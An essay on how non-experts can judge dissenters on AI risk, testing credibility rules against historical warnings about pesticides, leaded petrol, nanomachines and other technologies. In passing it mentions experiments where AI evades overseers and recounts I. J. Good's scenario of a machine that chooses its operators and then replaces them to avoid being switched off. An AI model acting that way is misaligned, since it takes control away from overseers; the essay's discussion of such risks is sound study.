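# AI risk and its sceptics: testing the rules for judging dissent

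## How to judge a dissenter without being an expert

AI risk, in the narrow sense, is the risk that advanced AI systems escape human control and cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. For years, most of the people who warned of it came from outside the AI profession. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute in 2000. Many experts dismissed the concern. AI laboratories and governments now discuss it openly, and some who still reject it present themselves as the dissenters.

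Most people who follow the argument cannot settle it on its technical merits, so they fall back on dissent heuristics, which are rules for judging a dissenter's credibility. They ask whether the dissenter has training in the field, whether other experts have come to agree, and who pays the dissenter. The rules are useful because most people who announce that a whole profession is mistaken are mistaken themselves. But anyone who had applied them strictly in the past would have dismissed some people who were right along with the cranks, and loosening the rules enough to accept those people would mean accepting many cranks too.

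Dissenters are hardest to judge when they are outsiders, people without recognised training, position or publications in the field whose experts they contradict or warn. The label depends on the field, so a distinguished physicist who warns about machine intelligence is still an outsider in computer science.

### Three claims under one name

People who argue about AI risk are often arguing about different claims. The modest claim is that losing control of advanced AI is likely enough to deserve serious research and preparation. The strong claim is that catastrophe is likely, or nearly certain, unless AI development changes course. Other claims are detailed forecasts of how AI would develop, for instance through an intelligence explosion, in which machine intelligence rises rapidly because AI systems improve AI systems.

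Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% will usually accept the modest claim and reject the strong one. An experiment in which an AI system evades its overseers gives some support to the modest claim but very little to the strong claim that catastrophe is nearly certain. A forecaster can be wrong about which techniques will work, or how fast, and still be right that control will be hard. Showing that loss of control is too improbable to bother with would refute both claims, but a good rebuttal of the strong claim does not refute the modest one.

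### Six tests

The general problem goes back at least to Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its modern form in *Experts* (2001), in which a novice faces two supposed experts who contradict each other and has no opinions in their field firm enough to check them against. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use and reaches a mixed verdict, "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

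Elizabeth Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, is more hopeful. She thinks anyone with a high-school education and access to the web can judge whether scientists are expert, honest and answerable to their critics, and whether the trustworthy ones agree. She demonstrates this with climate change, using little more than Wikipedia. Climate change is a favourable case because, in one survey she cites, 97% of climatologists who actively published on the subject agreed that human activity contributes significantly to warming. The Reuters Institute (2026) still gives her criteria their own section in a paper for journalists.

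Merging the two lists gives six tests.

| Test | What it measures | Nearest item in Goldman | Nearest item in Anderson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | Training, position and publications in the relevant field | Credentials and appraisals by other experts | Expertise |
| Argument | How well the case holds up against the opposing case | Arguments of the rival experts | None |
| Track record | How the person's earlier claims turned out | Past track records | None |
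| Response to criticism | Whether the person answers objections | Performance in debate | Epistemic responsibility |
| Interests | What the person gains if others believe the claim | Interests and biases | Honesty |
| Independent support | Whether others reached the same view by their own routes | Agreement from other experts | Consensus |

To judge standing, Anderson ranks people on eight levels of expertise. Laypersons are at the bottom, people with doctorates in unrelated sciences are not far above them, and leaders of the field are at the top. The weight of testimony rises steeply over the top three levels, which begin with scientists who publish regularly in the field. The ranking is of little use when nobody knows which field the question belongs to. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether explosives many orders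 of magnitude more powerful would soon be developed. Explosives experts would generally have said no, but physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes.

Credentials can also count against a dissenter unfairly. On Goldman's account, authorities certify people who have mastered a field's methods and who believe what the certifiers regard as its basic facts, so anyone who disputes those basics will tend to score badly for doing so. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* argues from empirical studies that experts are vulnerable to much the same cognitive biases as novices. Anderson herself grants scientists no special expertise on value judgements, and the modest claim includes a judgement about how much preparation a small chance of loss of control deserves. An AI researcher's standing is hardly relevant to that judgement, though it is relevant to how likely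 loss of control is.

Argument is harder for a novice to use, because most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot tell whether they are true. A novice can sometimes see that one side answers every point while the other leaves points unanswered, and the best explanation may be that the first side knows more. But skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can create the same impression without knowing more. An argument can also mislead by being easy to follow. Lewis describes a student who learns in an introductory economics class why a minimum wage must hurt workers, and considers the matter closed. Economists know that argument too and remain divided, so they presumably know things the student doesn't.

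Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only specialists can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to check. A novice who sees someone repeatedly get such questions right can infer that the person is an expert without becoming one, especially when there are too many possible answers for luck to be a likely explanation. The method only works for questions whose answers become known. Predictions of human extinction can't usefully be checked this way, so anyone who scores AI forecasters has to use related predictions, and success in predicting the speed of AI progress may not carry over to predictions about control. People also remember correct predictions more than wrong ones. Lewis compares admired contrarians to venture capitalists because both are right more often than chance but still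 wrong more often than right.

A layperson can judge how someone responds to criticism by looking at the form of the exchange. Anderson imagines an evolution denier who asserts that there are no transitional fossils, hears a palaeontologist list the fossil line that leads to modern whales, and then repeats the assertion. A layperson can see without knowing any palaeontology that he hasn't answered the objection. He would have passed the test if he had replied that two of the animals on the list were reptiles, even though that is false. Anderson also marks people down for failing to submit their work to peer-reviewed journals and for going to the press before they go to experts. That can be harsh on outsiders, because a layperson can't easily tell someone who avoids the journals from someone whose work the journals reject. She applies the test of repeated claims only where a dialogue has verifiably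 taken place, so it doesn't count against an expert who never read the dissenter's case, though such an expert hasn't refuted that case either.

The evidence that interests matter is strong. Friedberg and colleagues (1999), whom Goldman cites, compared published studies of new cancer drugs and found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of those with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Interests are also among the easiest things for a novice to look up, which makes the test easy to abuse. Both sides usually have them. A company may profit from dismissing a danger, and a charity that raises money to fight it may profit from alarm. Comparing the members of a field will not reveal a bias they all share. And a biased source's conclusions usually still depend at least partly on the truth, since, as Lewis points out, even a company that only wants favourable results gets them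 more easily if its drug works. He also asks people who explain the experts away how they are better.

Independent support is the test most open to miscounting. Anderson tells laypeople to look for literature reviews, surveys of experts and statements from scientific academies, and to suspend judgement until a consensus exists. Goldman points out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. An additional believer adds weight only if that person would be more likely to agree with the first if the claim were true than if it were false. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices may presume independence until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same intellectual field so often take their views, directly or indirectly, from the same third parties. His objection applies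 equally to a close circle of believers in AI risk and to a profession whose members picked up their dismissal of it from a few senior colleagues.

### What ridicule proves

The Galileo gambit is the fallacy of treating rejection or ridicule by experts as evidence that one is right. People who use it compare themselves to Galileo, who was right even though authorities condemned him. Most of them lack his expertise and evidence. Galileo had been a professor of mathematics, and others could repeat his telescope observations.

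The opposite mistake is to infer that someone is wrong because they are an outsider. This is an example of the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim because of its source, regardless of the evidence for it. Facts about a speaker can still matter a great deal. In one of Goldman's examples, someone resting in a parked car with closed eyes hears a man describe the make and colour of each passing vehicle, then looks up and sees that he is blindfolded. The listener no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions, but it would be a fallacy to conclude that the cars must be some other colour.

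Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes both errors visible. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the claim is true before the evidence comes in. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

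Suppose outsiders make 200 claims against expert opinion, of which 10 are true (these numbers are invented). The prior odds that a claim is true are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. Experts ridicule 8 of the 10 true claims (80%) and 171 of the 190 false ones (90%). The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and the posterior odds for a ridiculed claim are 8 to 171, or about 1 to 21. Learning that experts ridiculed a claim therefore lowers the probability that it is true from 5% to about 4.5%.

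For the Galileo gambit to work, experts would have to ridicule true claims more often than false ones. Dismissing a claim because experts ridiculed it is no better in this example, because the claim was nearly as improbable before the ridicule, and good evidence could have overcome those odds. If a claim passes a test that half of the true claims pass but only one in forty of the false ones do, the likelihood ratio is 20, and the odds move from 19 to 1 against to slightly better than even. Ridicule can also be strong evidence if experts are selective. If they had ridiculed only 2 of the 10 true claims, the probability that a ridiculed claim was true would have dropped to about 1.2%, so it is worth finding out whether the critics had read the argument. Goldman applies the same rule to a guru's followers. A follower who would agree whether the claim was true or false supplies a likelihood ratio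 of 1, which leaves the odds unchanged.

The prior is the weak point of this approach because it depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how often such claims prove right. A person who warns about AI has a very low prior when compared with everyone who ever claimed to have overturned a science, but may have a higher one when compared with people who warned of danger from a powerful new technology. There is no neutral procedure for choosing between these classes. Dissenters can also put themselves in a worse class by blaming expert rejection on prejudice, since most crackpots, Lewis observes, have a story of persecution to explain why the mainstream ignores them.

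### Believed, true, and reasonable at the time

Acceptance is easy to confuse with vindication. A claim is accepted when influential people or institutions come to believe it or act on it, and vindicated when evidence shows that it was true, or that it was well supported when its author made it. A government that opens an office to study AI risk has accepted that the risk is worth studying, but it may have done so because of new evidence, lobbying or fashion. IAI's *Scientific consensus needs dissent* warns against equating expert consensus with truth, while granting that experts are more likely than other people to be correct.

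Lewis comes close to combining the two. He advises anyone who thinks they have a decisive new argument to publish it and judge its strength by how far experts change their minds. This is good advice as long as the experts are responding to the argument. If they change their minds because of money or social pressure, the change is about as likely for a weak argument as for a strong one, so it is little evidence of the argument's strength.

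A claim can be true without having been reasonable to believe, so vindicating a dissenter requires checking both. A gambler who announces that a fair die will land on six has no grounds for saying so, even if it does. An engineer who gives a bridge a one-in-ten chance of failing in the next storm may be right even if the bridge survives. The modest claim is like the engineer's, in that it could be correct even if advanced AI arrives without disaster. But a disaster would not by itself show that those who predicted it decades earlier had adequate reasons. Judging them fairly requires reconstructing what a careful person could have known at the time.

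### How far to defer

Someone who applies all six tests well still has to decide how much weight to give their own opinion. Two works published in 2017 took opposite sides on this. In *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky argues that institutions can keep making an error when nobody inside them gains by correcting it, and that a careful outsider can sometimes recognise such cases and trust their own judgement there. Yudkowsky had a stake in the answer because he had spent years contradicting established experts.

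Lewis defends a strong form of the opposite policy, epistemic modesty, in which people should give their own conviction no more weight than that of any other equally capable judge. Suppose Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees and have heard all of each other's reasons, but Adam is still 80% sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice only 40%. A bystander who knew only this would settle on 60%, and over thousands of trees would be more accurate by averaging than by favouring either of them. Adam and Beatrice have no reason to do otherwise. Averaging more estimates helps further, since the average of ten independent estimates has about a third of the typical error of one. A layperson who disagrees with a real expert should move nearly all the way to the expert's view.

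The blog post *Epistemic modesty* (2017), which Yudkowsky's book had prompted, made very similar points, and its author noticed Lewis's essay only after finishing.

Lewis accepts that institutions go wrong in the ways such critics describe, but he denies that a good explanation of why experts fail shows that the critic will do better. He argues that even before psychology's replication crisis, published results in the field were more likely to be true than hypotheses in general. He concedes that deference does worse whenever the maverick is right, but answers that mavericks are more often wrong. He also admits that only a minority of epistemologists hold views like his, so a consistently modest person would defer to the majority and give up modesty. He avoids this by exempting modesty from its own rule, a fix he calls inelegant.

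The two disagree about whether anyone can tell in advance which expert communities have gone wrong. Lewis says he has looked for people who can and found none. But he still sees something for dissenters to do, because he separates what a person believes from their own reading of the evidence from what they believe after taking everyone else's into account. Yudkowsky could therefore have worked on AI risk for decades and published his reasons while granting that the experts who disagreed were probably right. Lewis concedes that most people may find it psychologically impossible to spend a life on a view they expect to be a dead end.

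## Earlier warnings about technology that came from outsiders

How much initial belief an outsider's warning deserves depends on how often such warnings have been right. Nobody keeps a register of them, so people argue from the cases they remember. Six well-known cases are Rachel Carson on pesticides, Clair Patterson on leaded petrol, Paul Ehrlich on famine, Eric Drexler on self-replicating machines, Paul Brodeur on power lines and Walter Wagner on the Large Hadron Collider. Carson and Patterson were largely right, and the other four warnings have not come true. The resulting success rate of one third depends heavily on who chose the list and how.

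### Pesticides and leaded petrol

Carson published *Silent Spring* in September 1962, when Americans had been spraying the insecticide DDT on farms, forests and suburbs for 17 years. She argued that persistent insecticides travel far from where people spray them, build up in the bodies of animals and humans, and kill the natural enemies of pests while the pests become resistant. She also suspected that they caused cancer, though she admitted to her editor that nobody could yet say what a lifetime of exposure did to people. She did not want to ban insecticides altogether.

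Rachel Carson had a master's degree in zoology and had spent 16 years as a biologist and editor in the federal government, but she had no doctorate and no post in entomology or toxicology. By 1962, when *Silent Spring* was published, she was making her living as a best-selling author. Anelli, Krupke and Prasad (2006), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring Part 1*, counted about 500 references in the book and classed 80% of them as scientific literature. They also found that professional entomologists had presented much of her argument before she did. In 1947, a committee of the American Association of Economic Entomologists warned that large-scale spraying was approaching "hazardous proportions", and that killing a pest's predators could lead to a worse outbreak later.

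Many experts attacked her all the same. Fredrick Stare, a Harvard nutritionist, saw no reason to call her a scientist. Krupke, Prasad and Anelli (2007), in *Professional Entomology and the 44 Noisy Years since Silent Spring Part 2*, describe how a chemical manufacturers' association reprinted his review and distributed it with the help of a nutrition foundation supported by 54 food and chemical companies. The pesticide makers' trade body spent more than $250,000 on its campaign against the book. Ecologists were kinder but still had criticisms. One reviewer checked 23 of her most striking examples and found the facts "essentially correct", but complained that she had been highly selective and had left out what pesticides had achieved. This was a large omission, since malaria cases in Sri Lanka fell from 3 million in 1946 to 29 in 1964 under a DDT programme. When the biologist Robert Rudd reached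 the same conclusions as her in a 1964 book for scientists, her opponents mostly ignored him.

Acceptance came quickly. Within eight months the President's Science Advisory Committee, in *Use of Pesticides* (1963), had made it a goal to eliminate persistent toxic pesticides, though it insisted that farmers and health officials must go on using pesticides. The committee also found the evidence behind some official safety limits inadequate. Some of the best evidence for Carson's claim came later, in 1967, when the British naturalist Derek Ratcliffe reported that peregrine falcon eggshells had become thinner since the 1940s. According to the US Fish and Wildlife Service's *The Environmental Quality Program*, a breakdown product of DDT stops birds from depositing calcium normally, so their eggs break before they hatch.

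The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cancelled most uses of DDT in 1972 and, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The US Federal Government Responds*, later banned or severely restricted all six compounds that Carson singled out. Bald eagles in the lower 48 states recovered from fewer than 500 pairs in 1963 to more than 5,000 in 1996, according to government figures reported in *25 Years After DDT Ban, Bald Eagles, Osprey Numbers Soar* by the Environmental Defense Fund, whose founders brought the original lawsuit against DDT. Carson's fears for human health remain less certain than her claims about wildlife. The EPA calls DDT a probable human carcinogen, citing liver tumours in animals.

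Patterson came to his warning by accident, because stray lead kept contaminating his samples. He was a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology who had worked out the age of the Earth from the lead in a meteorite. Caltech's *Getting the Lead Out* recounts how he traced the contamination. Seawater off California contained much more lead at the surface than further down, which suggested a recent source above. Snow high on Mount Lassen had the same mix of lead isotopes (forms of an element that differ in weight) as San Diego petrol and the air of Los Angeles, 500 miles away, while prehistoric sediments had a different mix. In 1965 he announced that Americans carried up to 100 times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors, and that it was probably poisoning them slowly.

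Few people could measure traces of lead as well as Patterson, but he had no training in medicine. His main opponent, Robert Kehoe, had studied lead in humans for 40 years and was medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the petrol additive. He argued that lead was a natural part of the human body and did no harm at ordinary levels. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, explains what was wrong with Kehoe's evidence. For an unexposed comparison group, Kehoe used workers from a factory that made the additive. When critics objected, he tested Mexican villagers instead, but they ate from dishes that contained lead.

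Kehoe would have seemed more credible than Patterson if judged by standing. When a journal asked him to review Patterson's 1965 paper, he recommended publishing it so that Patterson's faults would be on display, and called Patterson "woefully ignorant" of the field. At a Senate hearing in 1966, he claimed more experience with lead than anyone else alive. The tests of interests and independent support would have been better guides. Industry had supplied nearly all the money for lead research for decades, mostly to Kehoe, so a layperson who counted experts would have counted one man's data many times. Patterson also responded to Kehoe's evidence. When Kehoe told the senators that lead in Cincinnati's air had fallen, Patterson cited a national sampling network that showed it rising.

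Patterson lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute because of his position, after a visit from Ethyl representatives who, he said, tried to buy him with research funding. Part of this account rests on a letter he wrote in 1992 to Needleman, a researcher who studied lead and admired him. A National Research Council committee that left Patterson out reported in 1972 that it had no conclusive evidence of harm from low levels of lead. He served on the next committee, which gave his views a respectful hearing in 1980 and printed a chapter of his dissent. As lead came out of petrol, the average blood lead level in American children fell from 15 micrograms per decilitre in 1978 to 3.6 in the 1990s. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, according to the UN Environment Programme's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021).

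### Famine, nanomachines, power lines and a collider

Ehrlich had the best credentials of the six. He was a professor of biology at Stanford, but he studied butterflies and was an outsider in agriculture and demography. His case fits the list loosely, because he warned about population growth and what technology could not do about it. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. Experts were divided. Some agricultural writers were just as gloomy, and even Norman Borlaug, who bred the high-yielding wheat that did most to prove Ehrlich wrong, said in 1970 that the new wheat had provided a breathing space.

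India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970. Famines killed people in several countries during the decade, but the toll was in the low millions. Ehrlich's forecast had clearly failed by 1980, yet decades later he maintained that his book had been too optimistic. Borlaug also made a forecast that sounds as if it failed. He predicted mass starvation if the world gave up DDT and other pesticides. *Industrial and Agricultural Interests Fight Back*, on the Environment & Society Portal, recounts how DDT's main American manufacturer publicised his prediction. American farmers gave up DDT but kept using other pesticides, so nobody fully tested his claim.

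In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that could build things atom by atom. He warned that machines able to copy themselves from ordinary matter might escape control and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as grey goo. At the time, he had two degrees from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology but no doctorate, and the field he was writing about barely existed. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, objected in 2001 that the fingers of a robot arm made of atoms would be too thick and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler answered that he had proposed no such fingers, and that living cells already contain machinery that builds molecules.

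By 2004 Drexler himself had written that useful nanotechnology did not need self-replicating machines and that a runaway accident was unlikely. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering also saw no evidence that such machines would be built in the foreseeable future. Nobody has built one in the 40 years since Drexler's book, but this does not refute his warning, because he gave no date. The warning influenced others, including Yudkowsky, who made his own nanotechnology forecast when he was young.

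Brodeur is a difficult case for anyone who relies on track records. A staff writer at the *New Yorker* with no scientific training, he had reported on the dangers of asbestos from 1968 and the threat to the ozone layer from 1975, and had been right both times. In 1989 he argued that magnetic fields from power lines were giving children leukaemia and that utilities and officials were hiding it. He had some evidence from a 1979 study in Denver, which found that children who died of cancer were more likely to have lived near wiring that carried heavy currents.

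Physicists replied that the fields were too weak to damage cells by any known mechanism. In 1996 a National Research Council panel found no conclusive and consistent evidence that fields in the home cause cancer. The next year a National Cancer Institute study compared more than 600 children who had leukaemia with a similar number who did not, measured the fields in their homes, and found little to support a link. Still, the World Health Organization's cancer agency has classed such fields as possibly carcinogenic since 2002, because pooled studies show more leukaemia among the few children with the highest exposure. The higher rate may reflect bias in how researchers recruited families, and in any case the evidence is far from showing the epidemic and cover-up that Brodeur described.

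Wagner had a minor in physics and a career in nuclear medicine. In March 2008 he and a co-plaintiff sued in a federal court in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, answered that cosmic rays had been producing more violent collisions for billions of years. A careful critic could object that anything a cosmic ray creates would fly straight through the Earth, while a black hole from the collider might move slowly enough to stay. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this objection by pointing to white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop black holes made by cosmic rays. If the danger were real, those stars should have vanished long ago, but astronomers can still see them.

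The courts never ruled on the physics. The district court found it had no jurisdiction, and in 2010 an appeal court rejected Wagner's fear as speculative. The collider began high-energy collisions that spring and has since run for years without causing harm.

### An insider's warning and a disaster that never came

Insiders also have trouble getting a hearing, as Leo Szilard's case shows. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist in Britain, dismissed talk of power from atoms as moonshine. Szilard, a physicist who had worked with Einstein, read a report of the speech and soon conceived the chain reaction, in which each neutron that breaks up an atom releases more than one new neutron. He saw that it could make a bomb, patented the idea, and later handed the patent to the British navy to keep it secret.

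When Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, he did not know which element would work. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and within months Szilard and others had measured the neutrons released. Enrico Fermi still called a chain reaction a remote possibility. According to Szilard, Fermi explained that he meant about 10%, and the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. The exchange has the same form as the dispute between the modest claim and its critics. The first atomic bomb exploded in July 1945, but Germany never came close to completing the bomb that Szilard had feared.

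The warning about the Year 2000 bug also came from insiders. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some software would read 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little broke on 1 January 2000. People who did the work see this as proof that the repairs succeeded. Sceptics point out that countries which had prepared much less, such as Italy, had hardly more trouble. This may be partly because those countries depended less on old software, or used software that suppliers elsewhere had already corrected. The bug did cause errors, such as a Sheffield hospital's miscalculation of the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, but nobody can test how bad it would have been without the repairs.

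### Two counts of the same cases

A warning has a measurable mechanism, in the strict sense used here, if other people could at the time of the warning measure each main step from cause to harm.

| Case | Standing | Experts' reply | Outcome | Time until clear | Measurable mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carson, pesticides, 1962 | Zoologist and writer; outside entomology and toxicology | Industry, nutritionists and some entomologists hostile; ecologists mostly favourable | Right about wildlife; human harm less certain | 5 to 10 years | Yes |
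| Patterson, leaded petrol, 1965 | Leading geochemist; outside medicine | Toxicologists hostile | Right | About 15 years | Yes |
| Ehrlich, famine, 1968 | Professor of biology; outside agriculture | Divided | Wrong | About 12 years | In part: population and harvests, but not future yields |
| Drexler, nanomachines, 1986 | Engineer without a doctorate | Leading chemist called the machines impossible | Has not happened | Still open | No |
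| Brodeur, power lines, 1989 | Journalist | Physicists and review panels unconvinced | Not confirmed; small doubt remains | About 8 years | In part: fields, but no known effect on cells |
| Wagner, collider, 2008 | Minor in physics | Physicists rejected it with detailed reasons | Wrong | About 2 years | No |
| *Contrast:* Szilard, atomic bomb, 1933 | Physicist; insider | Leading physicists doubtful | Right | 12 years | Not until 1939 |
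| *Contrast:* Year 2000 bug, 1990s | Programmers; insiders | Broad agreement that repairs were needed | Little broke after large repairs | Still disputed | Yes |

If the class is any outsider's warning about technology, the score is 2 out of 6. If it includes only warnings with a measurable mechanism, the score is 2 out of 2. That second score excludes Brodeur and Ehrlich, who are partial cases because magnetic fields, population and grain harvests are all easy to measure. Including them lowers the score to 2 out of 4. The narrower definition was also written after the results were known, so it is hard to be sure they didn't influence it.

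It is still worth distinguishing warnings that others can check from those they can't. Patterson's rivals could build a clean laboratory and check his results, and biologists could weigh eggshells, so these warnings gained support that didn't depend on trusting the people who gave them. Szilard's case is a reason not to require such support, because he was right about the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 even though he knew of no element that would sustain one.

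### Why neither count is a frequency

Even if these six cases were a random sample, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 4% to 78%. The sample is far from random, because people remember warnings that prove right or fail spectacularly. An outsider who wrongly told a newspaper in 1965 that some food additive would poison the nation has left hardly any trace.

The effect on the count can be very large. Suppose people remember every true warning but only one false warning in 20 (an invented figure). The four failures in the table would then stand for 80, and the success rate would be 2 in 82, or about 2.4%. Now suppose a new warning passes a test that true warnings pass 20 times as often as false ones. Two people who agreed completely about this evidence would still reach different conclusions if one started from 2 in 6 and the other from 2 in 82. The first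 would think the warning about 91% likely to be true, and the second would think it 33% likely.

People can also forget a true warning, either because nobody heeded it and someone with higher standing later took the credit, or because people heeded it so well that the danger never appeared. The Year 2000 bug may be an example of the second. But false alarms are much easier to forget than disasters, so the remembered cases probably make outsiders look more reliable than they were.

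Someone who wants to praise or condemn outsiders can also change their record considerably by choosing where each field ends. Carson had spent her career among government biologists and was repeating what some entomologists had said in their own journals. Patterson was an insider in the science of measuring lead, and Needleman notes that three health scientists had warned in 1925 that the additive would spread lead through the population. Reclassifying Carson and Patterson as insiders would leave the outsiders right in 0 out of 4 cases. Ehrlich could also be reclassified, since population biology was his subject, and that would remove one of the outsiders' failures.

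If a warning of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Survivors will therefore always find that such warnings have a success rate of zero, whether the danger was one in a billion or one in three. This applies to Drexler's and Wagner's warnings. Philosophers disagree about how much, if anything, survival proves about past risk. The practical answer is to use evidence that doesn't depend on our survival, as Giddings and Mangano did. If the danger had been real, white dwarfs would have been missing from the sky, whatever had happened to the Earth. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be smaller failures of control that people survive and can study.

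### False alarms that governments acted on

Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They searched for cases in which governments had regulated a danger that turned out not to exist. The agency's first volume, in 2001, had covered only warnings that governments ignored. Its editors had asked industry for examples of needless precaution but received none they considered suitable.

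The two researchers searched the literature for terms such as "false positives" and "health scares", interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 alleged false alarms. They checked each one against scientific reviews, starting with those of international bodies. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose that risk.

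Only four of the 88 cases qualified. American officials ordered a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin in 1977, were slow to allow food irradiation, and encouraged farmers in 1971 to plant extra maize against a blight that did not return. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, and about a third were unsettled. The rest were mostly alarms that no regulator had acted on, cases whose critics had considered only one of several risks, or cases where removing one danger would have created another.

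Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count supports only the narrower conclusion that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when the evidence doesn't show it. The unsettled third of the cases were not counted as false alarms, but they are not proven dangers either. All 88 cases were complaints about regulation, and nobody knows how many warnings there were altogether, so four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings prove false. The clearest example of a false warning missing from the four is the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no link, and British parents vaccinated fewer children because of the claim, but health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the claim was not counted.

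The larger difficulty is that the study cannot show how often outsiders raise false alarms. It counts a warning only if it persuaded a government, and those warnings tend to come from insiders. The swine flu alarm began when 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a virus resembling the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Government scientists recommended a vaccine, and about 40 million people received it before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. Wagner and Drexler persuaded no regulator, so neither man's warning could have counted as a false alarm under the study's definition, however wrong it was.

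### Is AI risk one more technology panic?

Many people who dismiss AI risk use past technologies as their reference class. They argue that new technologies have always frightened people, that the fears have usually proved foolish, and that the fear of AI will too. At a *New York Times* conference in December 2024, the venture capitalist Sarah Guo claimed that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world.

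Early fears about railways and electricity were of local harm, and some of them were sensible. Victorian doctors speculated that the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers insane, and newspapers spread the idea. New Yorkers feared electricity in the 1880s partly because overhead wires were killing people, including a lineman who died in full view of a crowd, and they demanded that the wires be buried. There is little trace of any serious body of scientists arguing that railways or electric light would exterminate humanity. The collider did provoke fears of extinction, but the relevant experts overwhelmingly judged it safe and could explain why. AI researchers have reached no such agreement, and some of the most cited fear that AI could cause extinction.

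The argument is also partly circular. People call a fear a panic once they believe it was unfounded, so a list of technology panics leaves out the warnings that proved right, such as those about lead in petrol. Anyone who puts AI risk on the list is assuming that the fear is unfounded, unless they can point to some feature, visible beforehand, that separates the panics from the correct warnings.

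Ehrlich assumed that farming would hardly change while population grew, and those who predict catastrophe from AI may similarly underrate the people working to prevent it. That objection applies much more to the strong claim, which is true only if such efforts fail, than to the modest claim, which is a reason to make them. Sceptics can also say that the lack of any earlier extinction scare with expert backing sets no precedent for believing in AI risk, even if it removes one for dismissing it. Experts have joined panics before, including the doctors who wrote about railway madness.

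Taken strictly, the panic argument is a claim about the prior probability that AI is dangerous. It can justify asking for good evidence before accepting the danger, but it can't replace examining that evidence. The table gives believers no better grounds for citing Carson and Patterson. In the early 2000s, the warning about AI was more like Drexler's than Patterson's, because the machines it concerned did not exist and sceptical experts had nothing to measure.

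## The Singularity Institute as a careful observer could have seen it in 2008

By the end of 2008, anyone who wanted to judge the warning about AI had a good deal to read. Yudkowsky had published a long chapter that year, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had presented a paper. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had been writing about superintelligent machines for a decade. AI researchers had written little in reply, and the panel of researchers that found the concern unconvincing did not meet until 2009.

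### Experts had said it first

The label "outsider" fits the people at the Singularity Institute better than it fits their idea. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces that idea through the early history of computing. In 1951 Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, wrote in 1959 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "explosion", which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. In 1965 he named it the "intelligence explosion". He thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

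Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure its purpose is the one we really want. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online reference work, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and a co-author still cited this as an unsolved problem in 2016.

Good also saw why people could not rely on switching off the power. In 1970 he imagined a machine that recommends its own operators, advises paying them well, picks older men who don't worry about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. He wanted an association to study the question and hoped people would discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, but they did not.

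These men knew computing as well as anyone, but nobody was an expert on machines that did not exist. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, 2023) describes most thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative, and Turing admitted in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views on machine intelligence. Muehlhauser was also running the Singularity Institute when he compiled his list. He was looking for the first appearance of each worry, so he had no reason to include experts who saw nothing to worry about. One of these, Arthur Samuel, had written a famous program that learned to play checkers. In 1960 he published a refutation of Wiener, arguing that machines have no will of their own.

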